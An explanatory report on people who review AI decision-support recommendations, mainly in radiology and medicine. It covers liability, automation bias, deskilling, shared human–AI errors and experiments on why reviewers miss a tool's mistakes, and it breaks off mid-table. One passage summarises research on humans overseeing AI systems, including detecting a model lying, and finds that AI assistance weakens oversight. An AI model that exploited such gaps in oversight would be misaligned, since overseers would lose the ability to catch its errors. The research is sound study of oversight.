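# Human responsibility and skill when staff work alongside AI decision-support tools

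## What a human reviewer of AI recommendations does and answers for

A decision-support tool is a computer system that recommends, flags, scores or drafts, but leaves the final decision to a person. That person, the reviewer, accepts, corrects or rejects the output. Organisations keep a reviewer partly to catch the tool's mistakes and partly so that somebody answers for the decision.

Suppose a radiologist reads a CT scan of a patient's head that software has already analysed without marking anything. The radiologist sees nothing either and signs the scan off as normal, but the patient has a bleed in the brain and suffers permanent damage. This is a shared error, meaning a case that both the reviewer and the tool get wrong.

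It is unclear how far the radiologist is responsible for the missed bleed. The software's miss might be an excuse, since it suggests that the bleed was hard to see, or it might not, since the radiologist was there to catch what the software missed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that experts know of few established legal precedents in fields like radiology. Mock jurors described by Medicine@Brown (2025) sided with the patient half the time when both the software and the radiologist had missed a bleed, compared with just over 56% when nobody mentioned AI.

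The other question is how years of this work affect the radiologist's skill. Reading thousands of scans alongside the software might improve that skill, or it might teach the radiologist to look less carefully, which would matter most when the software is wrong or out of service.

### How many people work this way

General surveys of AI use at work overstate how many people review AI recommendations. Gallup's ongoing survey of US employees, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 16% used AI at work daily in August 2026 and 53% used it at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. But *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), also based on Gallup data, reported that people use AI at work mostly for writing, research and problem-solving. Much of that use involves no recommendation for anyone to approve.

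The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a headline figure of 81% of US physicians using AI, but this includes 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offers. It found that 72% had worked at least one use into their own practice. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

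Imaging is well ahead of the rest of medicine in using AI. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, and 58% used it to help spot features on scans. In 81% of cancer centres, software outlined tumours and organs for radiotherapy and an oncologist then checked the outlines. These figures count departments and centres, so they don't show how many scans or staff are involved.

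### What the reviewer sees, and when

In a tool-first arrangement, the reviewer sees the recommendation before forming a view. Studies cited in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people decide faster this way and feel more confident. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* distinguishes two versions of this arrangement in imaging. With a "concurrent reader", marks appear while the radiologist reads the whole image. With a "first reader", the software analyzes the images beforehand and the radiologist examines the candidates it picked out. A radiologist who examines only those candidates is unlikely to find anything the software missed.

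In a judge-first workflow, the reviewer records an opinion before seeing the tool's output. Many approved imaging products work roughly like this, with the radiologist reading once without the software and then again with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a stricter form for accountants, in which the interface would hide the AI's answer until the accountant had entered a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or tie accountants to a mistaken first estimate.

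The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* cites research in which judging first reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, but also a study that found no significant difference in accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians diagnosing cases, those who consulted an AI first scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who consulted it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. Judging first has a separate advantage because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the tool could influence them.

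The person and the tool can also work in parallel, neither seeing the other's answer, with a rule for combining the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for this because, when the tool acts as an adviser, the human alone has to tell good advice from bad. Breast screening offers the best-studied examples, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering 1.03 million examinations. In the most common design, software replaced one radiologist, and disagreements between it and the remaining radiologist went to another specialist. A simpler design recalled the woman for further tests if either the radiologist or the software found something. Under both rules, a mammogram that the radiologist and the software each read as normal goes no further,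 so these designs don't guard against a cancer that both miss.

A more cautious version keeps both radiologists and runs the software after they have read the mammogram. If they agree that it is normal but the software flags it, an arbitrator reviews it. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) summarises a prospective study in which this approach found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women screened.

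Finally, the tool can act as a filter that determines which cases a person sees at all. In the gate-keeper designs that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, software cleared the lowest-risk mammograms, between 20% and 70% of the total, and no radiologist read them. Some designs also had the software recall the highest-scoring women automatically. The Swedish MASAI trial was more conservative and used the score only to allocate effort:

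| Software's risk score | Radiologists who read the mammogram | Software's marks on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Hidden |
| 8–9 | One | Shown |
| 10 | Two | Shown |

In pooled results, the filtering designs found about as many cancers as ordinary double reading and recalled 11% fewer women. But most of the studies in the review were simulations on past examinations, so they provide little evidence of how radiologists behave when they know a filter has screened the examinations first.

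### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A good deal of confusion about reviewers comes from using "responsibility" in more than one sense. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) uses the word to mean a duty fixed in advance, such as a radiologist's duty to read a scan. The word can also mean moral responsibility, or whether a person deserves blame for what happened, which usually depends on what the person could have known and controlled.

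A person is accountable for a decision when they must explain and answer for it to someone who can impose consequences. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* follows a 2007 analysis by Bovens, which identifies five elements of accountability: an actor, a forum (such as a court, supervisor or auditor), a relationship between them, an account, and consequences. Liability is narrower than accountability and means a legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty for harm.

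The radiologist who missed the bleed could be accountable without being liable. The hospital might call the radiologist to a review meeting to explain the reading, while a court finds that a competent radiologist could have missed such a faint bleed. Or a court might find the radiologist liable even though colleagues mostly blame the manager who scheduled twice the usual number of scans for that shift. The software cannot be accountable, liable or to blame, although its maker can. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* states that, under current law, liability does not pass to the AI system as long as the radiologist or clinician makes the final decision.

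If the software had been a filter and had cleared the scan without anyone reading it, no radiologist would have handled the case. The people who chose the tool and set its cut-off would have had to answer for the result.

*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma about tools that restrict what a human overseer can do. The restriction may make decisions safer, but it may also undermine the genuine moral responsibility that was a reason for having an overseer. A reviewer with no time, no independent information or no real power to refuse can still be formally recorded as responsible for the decision. Physicians seem aware of this problem. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, they ranked clear liability rules first.

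### Errors of reliance and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output instead of checking for oneself. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a mammography study in which trainees were right about 80% of the time when the AI was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The bias can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.

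The missed bleed may be an omission error, in which the radiologist searched less carefully because the software had not marked the image. But the same radiologist might have missed the bleed without the software, in which case the two errors merely coincided. The signed report would read the same either way. An opinion recorded before the software's output appeared would help to distinguish the two cases, but most tool-first workflows do not record one.

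Skill means how well a person does the task without the tool. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a study of Polish colonoscopy centres reported that endoscopists found fewer growths in the bowel without AI after they had got used to working with it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the tool did the work that would have taught it. Radiology trainees face this risk when software flags urgent scans and moves them to the top of the list, because they lose the chance to look at the images without already knowing that something is there.

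Physicians worry more about never-skilling, where trainees never develop a skill, than about losing their own skills. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% were somewhat or very concerned about loss of skills in current students and residents, and 28% about loss in themselves. The survey measured opinions, and people may find decline easier to imagine in others.

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quoted the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once feared that colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. This is reassuring only to the extent that surgeons can use the newer methods to fix the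 problems those methods cause.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Long before current AI, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation can wear away the skill it depends on. The paper focused on industrial plants and included some examples from aircraft flight decks.

Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both jobs draw on skills that operators used to maintain by running the plant themselves. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This control fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result,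 which classroom teaching cannot replace. Operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the usual actions will not work, so they need more than average skill at a time when lack of practice has left them with less.

If a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task".

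The paper also anticipated never-skilling. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge noted a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. She therefore suggested, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful systems, which seldom need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

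In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They argue that extended use of agents erodes the capacities that oversight requires, and that novices may never develop the expertise to step in.

Bainbridge's argument applies less closely to radiologists than to plant operators. An operator may wait months for a failure and then have minutes to act, whereas a radiologist judges scans all day with the images in view, so some practice continues, though how much depends on the workflow. Bainbridge observed that a person who follows a computer's advice gets no practice at working out the answer. This describes radiologists who see the tool's output first far better than those who judge the scan first. A tool that filters out the easy scans removes a different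 kind of practice, because radiologists learn to recognize abnormal scans partly by seeing many normal ones. Bainbridge drew on studies of vigilance and comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators, but did not measure the same people before and after automation. The paper therefore gives a reason to expect skill to fade but does not estimate how quickly.

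## When the person and the tool are wrong on the same cases

A second check prevents errors only if it is right on cases that the first check gets wrong. Suppose a radiologist misreads 95 scans in every 1,000 and the software misreads 75. The radiologist could catch all 75 of the software's mistakes if the two never misread the same scan, but none of them if the radiologist misreads those 75 scans too. The error rates are the same either way, so a hospital can't tell from them alone how much protection it gets from using both the radiologist and the software.

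### Counting shared errors

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure error overlap on their own cases before they adopt a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Every case goes into one of four cells, depending on whether the clinician and the model were each right. Their worked example uses invented figures for 1,000 cases:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
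|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 (both right) | 60 (tool-only errors) | 905 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 (person-only errors) | 15 (shared errors) | 95 |
| **Total** | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Errors are independent if a mistake by one party doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The rate of shared errors would then be the product of the two error rates, 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071, or about 7 cases in 1,000. The example has 15, which is 2.1 times as many.

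Another common measure is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both parties err on exactly the same cases:

phi = (shared rate − product of the error rates) ÷ √(0.095 × 0.905 × 0.075 × 0.925) = 0.0079 ÷ 0.077 ≈ 0.10

The ratio of 2.1 and the correlation (phi) of 0.10 describe the same table, but the ratio makes the overlap in errors sound much larger. When errors are rare, a few extra shared errors can double the ratio and barely change phi. A more useful measure of a reviewer's value is often the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer gets right when working alone. In the example, this is 60 out of 75, or 80%, compared with the 90.5% expected if the errors were independent.

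All these figures are for clinicians who have not seen the tool's answer. Suppose clinicians now see it first and accept half of the wrong answers they would have avoided alone. Thirty tool-only errors become shared errors, and the shared error rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, even though neither the clinicians nor the tool have become less accurate alone. Clinicians would presumably also accept some of the tool's correct answers, so the last column below assumes that doing so corrects half of the person-only errors.

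| Errors per 1,000 cases | Clinician decides alone | Accepts half of the tool-only errors | Also accepts half of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Person-only errors | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Clinician's total errors | 95 | 125 | 85 |

In the last column, the clinician makes fewer mistakes than before, so a hospital that tracked only final accuracy would see an improvement. But the clinician now shares more than half of the remaining mistakes with the tool, compared with about one in six before. Questions about who is responsible for a shared error would therefore come up more often, even though patients were better off overall.

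### The audit and its sample-size problem

In the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose, a clinician records a diagnosis and plan for each case unaided, and the hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information. Assessors then score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. This first round shows which errors the clinician and the model could each correct, but not whether those errors would be corrected in practice, so the hospital repeats the exercise with clinicians using the model.

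The hospital also sets its limits in advance. Amoei and colleagues suggest one limit of 1.2 times the number of shared errors expected if the person and the tool erred independently, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. Their worked example exceeds this limit, which would be 8.6 shared errors per 1,000 cases, because it has 15, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 25.

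An audit of 1,000 cases can expose a serious overlap in errors, but it can almost never rule one out. A pair with independent errors would produce about 7 shared errors in 1,000 cases, which is so close to the limit that chance could easily push the count over it. The pair would pass only if the hospital found no more than 2, few enough to be confident that the true rate was below the limit. Amoei and colleagues calculate that an independent pair would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Nearly all the other 1,000-case audits would be inconclusive, and the hospital would then have to assess more cases or restrict how it used the tool.

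Nobody appears to have published this four-way count for unaided clinicians and a language model on a hospital's own cases. The best available evidence comes from test questions and collections of past cases.

### Why errors coincide

Some cases are hard for everyone. Software engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently.

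Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated tests. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions failed independently.

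Students who worked separately had made the same subtle mistakes. Copying is an unlikely explanation, since the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but the computer's rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. The programs were short, at about 1,000 lines or fewer, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

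Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why this could happen. They defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs by randomly chosen programmers, the joint failure rate equals the rate expected under independence plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. The failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally difficult.

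The same reasoning applies to scans. Suppose that 90% of scans are easy, with a 5% chance of a misreading, and 10% are hard, with a 50% chance. A radiologist will misread 9.5% of all scans. Two such radiologists working in separate rooms will both misread 2.7% of scans, which is three times the 0.9% expected if their errors were independent.

A radiologist and a piece of software may find different scans hard, so how often they are wrong on the same scan depends on how closely their difficulties match. If the scans that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, they could share even fewer errors than they would if their errors were independent. Results from breast screening are mixed. Amoei and colleagues cite *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that growths radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

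Other screening studies found that people and AI miss somewhat different cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), at least one human first reader missed 15 of 95 cancers and the AI missed 8. Four of the 15 appeared as asymmetries or areas of increased density, a type that the AI never missed. Seven of the 8 that the AI missed were masses, and these tended to be small. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) also found that the AI missed smaller cancers than human readers did (median 9 mm versus 21 mm). But the AI and the human readers had disagreed on all 26 cancers it examined, so it can't show how often both miss the same one.

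When a radiologist and the software both miss a bleed in the brain, the software's miss is a better excuse for the radiologist if more of their shared errors come from hard cases. In Amoei and colleagues' example, the clinician errs on 20% of the cases the tool gets wrong and 8.6% of those it gets right.

A tool can also inherit people's mistakes. If radiologists labelled the scans used to train the software and routinely overlooked one kind of bleed, the software will have learned to treat that kind as normal. Amoei and colleagues suggest that language models may similarly pick up misleading rules of thumb from human-written medical text. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much it causes people's and tools' errors to overlap.

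Models trained on human text don't make exactly the same errors as physicians. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) compared physicians with several language models on written cases. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed.

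Models seem to share more errors with one another than with people. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell real photographs of the kind used in legal disputes from AI-generated fakes. The correlation between people's and models' correctness was 0.26 to 0.34, while between pairs of models it was 0.66 to 0.84. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. One of these fakes showed burnt toast served next to fresh diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would plate burnt food that way, but all four models called it real.

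The low correlation between people and models is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because participants did no better than chance on the two most convincing image generators, and random guesses don't correlate with anything. Still, Tan and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a second AI model can replace a human reviewer, because the second model will often miss what the first one missed.

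Finally, the person and the tool can make the same error because one follows the other. Automation bias leads reviewers to follow the tool, but the tool can also follow the person. In the *From Tool to Teammate* trial, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. An organisation has more control over this cause of shared errors than over the difficulty of its cases, because it decides who sees whose answer and when.

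### How often people are right where AI is wrong

The largest relevant dataset comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It contains 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items by 416 people recruited online. The tasks resembled the work of checking AI systems, such as deciding whether a model was lying, a plan for a robot was unsafe or a factual answer was correct. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

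Without assistance, people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI model Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Both were wrong on the other 22.0%, about 1.7 times the share expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between errors (phi) averaged 0.41 for pairs of people and models, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

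Shi and colleagues then studied people who had help from a model. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Task split into parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
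| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's candidates, the share of items that both the person and the model got wrong rose from 22.0% to about 27.6%. The participants resembled the hypothetical clinicians above, who gained from the tool's correct answers but became less able to catch its wrong ones. Offering alternatives didn't help much. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on a dataset about which reply people preferred.

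These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited for each condition in a separate study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. The table also uses the models' errors when answering alone, which didn't always match the advice people saw. On two datasets, for example, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. The drop appeared with both kinds of assistance, but these limitations make its size uncertain.

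*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found that people had less to contribute. It compared the answers of more than 420 members of the public with those of GPT-5-mini on 1,886 items. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of all items. The AI scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between their answers scored 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone that was too small to distinguish from chance.

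The gap between 8.9% and 12.7% probably reflects differences in accuracy more than differences in how much human and AI errors overlap. Given the accuracies in each study, if the errors were independent, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 16% of items in the earlier study and 22% in the later one. The observed rates were both a little under 60% of those figures. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, which left more errors for people to correct. They counted the majority view of three people, so a single reviewer would probably correct fewer.

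The two studies also differ on what happens when people see the AI's answers. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two likeliest answers on the items where it was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. People may find it easier to resist a model's errors on items where it has low confidence than on items where it is confidently wrong.

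In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing a language model's answers. The number of cases that the model and both groups of physicians all got wrong fell from 4 to 3. This drop offers limited reassurance because, before assistance, the model had been wrong on only those 4 cases, and most physicians had been wrong on them too. There were no cases that only the model had got wrong, so physicians had almost no opportunity to create new shared errors by deferring to it.

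### What agreement is worth

Error overlap also affects how confident a reviewer should be after agreeing with the tool. Take two readers who are each right 90% of the time, on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is:

(0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 ÷ 0.82 = 98.8%

Suppose a person and a tool each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If one copies the other, they always agree and are right 90% of the time. If they share half of their errors, then when they agree, their shared answer is right 94.4% of the time. A reviewer who sees them agree and assumes their errors are independent, when the tool's answer is effectively a copy, will think the chance of error is 1.2% when it is really 10%.

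Correlation neglect is treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. It can have greater consequences for rare conditions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%, which could well justify treatment. But if the AI's flag only repeats the physician's, the chance is still 6.5%.

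Amin and colleagues modeled mathematically when this mistake makes assistance harmful. In their model, the person and the AI each average a set of clues about an unknown quantity, and the overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Seeing the AI's estimate can make the person less accurate only if they fail to allow for the overlap correctly, for example by ignoring it and so counting the shared clues twice.

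If λ is below one half, even a person who double-counts does better with the AI than without it. If λ is above one half, a weak AI makes that person's estimates worse. An AI's precision is higher when its estimates vary less around the truth, and the AI helps only if its precision exceeds (2λ − 1) times the combined precision of the person's clues and the background knowledge available to everyone. For example, if λ is 0.75 and the background knowledge is as precise as the person's clues, the AI must be more precise than those clues to help. An AI that precise would do better alone than the person would with its help.

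The result is theoretical. It assumes that people ignore the overlap completely, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real settings to future work. Shared clues are also not the same as shared errors, although a reviewer and a tool that rely on the same blurry image are likely to go wrong together. Still, the model suggests that a tool is most useful to a reviewer when it draws on something the reviewer lacks, such as thousands of earlier cases or a test result the reviewer has not seen.

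An organisation shouldn't treat high agreement between reviewers and the tool as proof that either is accurate. Amoei and colleagues advise against trying to maximise agreement, since reviewers and the tool may sometimes agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement gives staff a reason to look at a case again, but a shared error doesn't, so an organisation has to check some of the cases on which everyone agreed to find such errors before they cause harm.

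## Why reviewers let the tool's errors through

To correct a wrong recommendation, a reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, search for evidence, weigh it against the recommendation and override the tool. If the software misses a bleed on a scan and the radiologist signs the scan off, the radiologist could have failed at any of these steps. The radiologist may have suspected nothing, looked only briefly, seen a faint shadow but trusted the software over it, or had doubts but felt that overriding the software wasn't worth the extra work.

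Wrong advice can do harm even when people are free to ignore it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

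Half of the physicians received AI recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They also put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% versus 90.5%, or 18 points after adjustment). Both averages include the three cases on which everyone had correct advice. If the errors lowered performance only on the other three, the losses there were about twice as large. But the comparison group had correct advice on every case, so the trial doesn't show how much worse the misled physicians did than they would have without AI.

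### Noticing and searching

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

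Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke the definitions they had been given. To find those errors, participants had to understand the definitions as well as compare numbers. They spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 on tables with correct ones, so the errors did not generally slow them down.

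Reviewers find a tool's omissions harder to catch than its false alarms. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. In one of the studies, people had more trouble detecting a target that the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. A radiologist can check a false mark by looking at that spot on the scan, but has to search the whole image to find a missed bleed.

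Reviewers also check less when it takes more effort. In a study of job selection that Romeo and Conti describe, people who reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. People checked less when the dashboard gave each candidate a single matching score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse.

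Researchers sometimes distinguish automation bias from automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely because it seems reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that the two overlap and arise from the same processes of attention and decision-making. In practice, it is often impossible to tell whether a reviewer looked at the tool's output and deferred to it or never really looked.

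### Expecting the tool to be right

When a tool is rarely wrong, a reviewer needs stronger evidence to conclude that it has made a mistake. Suppose the software is wrong on 1 scan in 100, and the radiologist sees a shadow that is ten times as likely to appear when the software is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the software is wrong rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. If the software were wrong on 1 scan in 4, the same shadow would raise the odds from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77%.

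Radiologists can therefore reasonably believe the more reliable software, and they will usually be right. But a 9% chance of a missed bleed is ample reason to look again, so it is a mistake to stop searching because they trust the tool.

Reviewers are probably less watchful at work than they were in the experiments, because the experiments contained so many errors. Half of the misled group's cases in Qazi and colleagues' trial had errors, as did four of the seven tables that counted in *Bias in the Loop*. A reviewer who meets one error in several hundred cases has much less reason to expect another. But professionals have more at stake than people answering an online survey, which could make them more careful.

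It is less clear how quickly people form these expectations. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong and found no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven. Three suggestions may have been too few to change participants' existing beliefs about AI.

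### Weighing the evidence against the recommendation

Even a reviewer who has all the evidence may stay too close to the tool's answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial figure or opinion. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested for anchoring in 1,339 Greek teachers, using a task that required almost no searching.

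Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposed mark supposedly came from a colleague or an AI, and the teacher then gave a mark. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair one.

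| Proposed mark | Supposedly from a colleague | Supposedly from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%. It made no significant difference for lenient marks.

The label accounted for only a small part of the error. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points away from the fair mark, and teachers who thought a colleague had been too harsh still ended up nearly 1.5 points away. Goulas and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. But no group graded the work without a proposed mark, so some of the gap may reflect the teachers' own standards.

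It is not clear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and they estimate that teachers' ratings of the grader's ability explain about 73% of the effect. But teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying that choice.

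Reviewers may also accept advice because it matches what they already think. Three studies in Romeo and Conti's review, including one of 124 police officers, found that this confirmation bias explained professionals' behaviour better than a general tendency to follow AI. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain why people sometimes follow wrong advice from an AI they say they distrust. In one study, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI but relied on it anyway. Either bias can lead the reviewer to make the same error as the tool. A radiologist who leans towards reading a scan as normal may stop looking once the software appears to agree.

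### The cost of overriding

Accepting a recommendation usually takes one click, while rejecting it can mean more work. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this extra work by requiring half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error. These participants flagged fewer suggestions and let more errors through than the others.

However, they were no less accurate overall. They handled 68% of suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for participants who only had to flag errors, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. The extra work had also discouraged them from rejecting correct figures. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on which mistake does more harm. It would be a bad one in a hospital where a missed bleed leads to brain damage but a false alarm only requires a second look at a scan.

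A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or participants may already have been doing their best.

Many workplaces have a similar imbalance. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers behave the same way when rejecting an AI's recommendation requires extra documentation. Officers may also hesitate to reject a recommendation because they might have to defend the decision to a manager who trusts the tool. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* worked alone online and had nobody to contradict, so the experiment did not measure the effect of this social pressure.

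### Carrying the tool's errors into unaided work

People can go on making a tool's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, first demonstrated this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue samples with dark and light cells and had to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark. (For half of them, the rule was reversed.) The supposed AI was right about every type of sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always called positive although they were negative.

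The task was easy, and people working alone rarely got these samples wrong. The table shows the share of the samples that participants misclassified in two of the experiments, which involved 199 and 197 people recruited online.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
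| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

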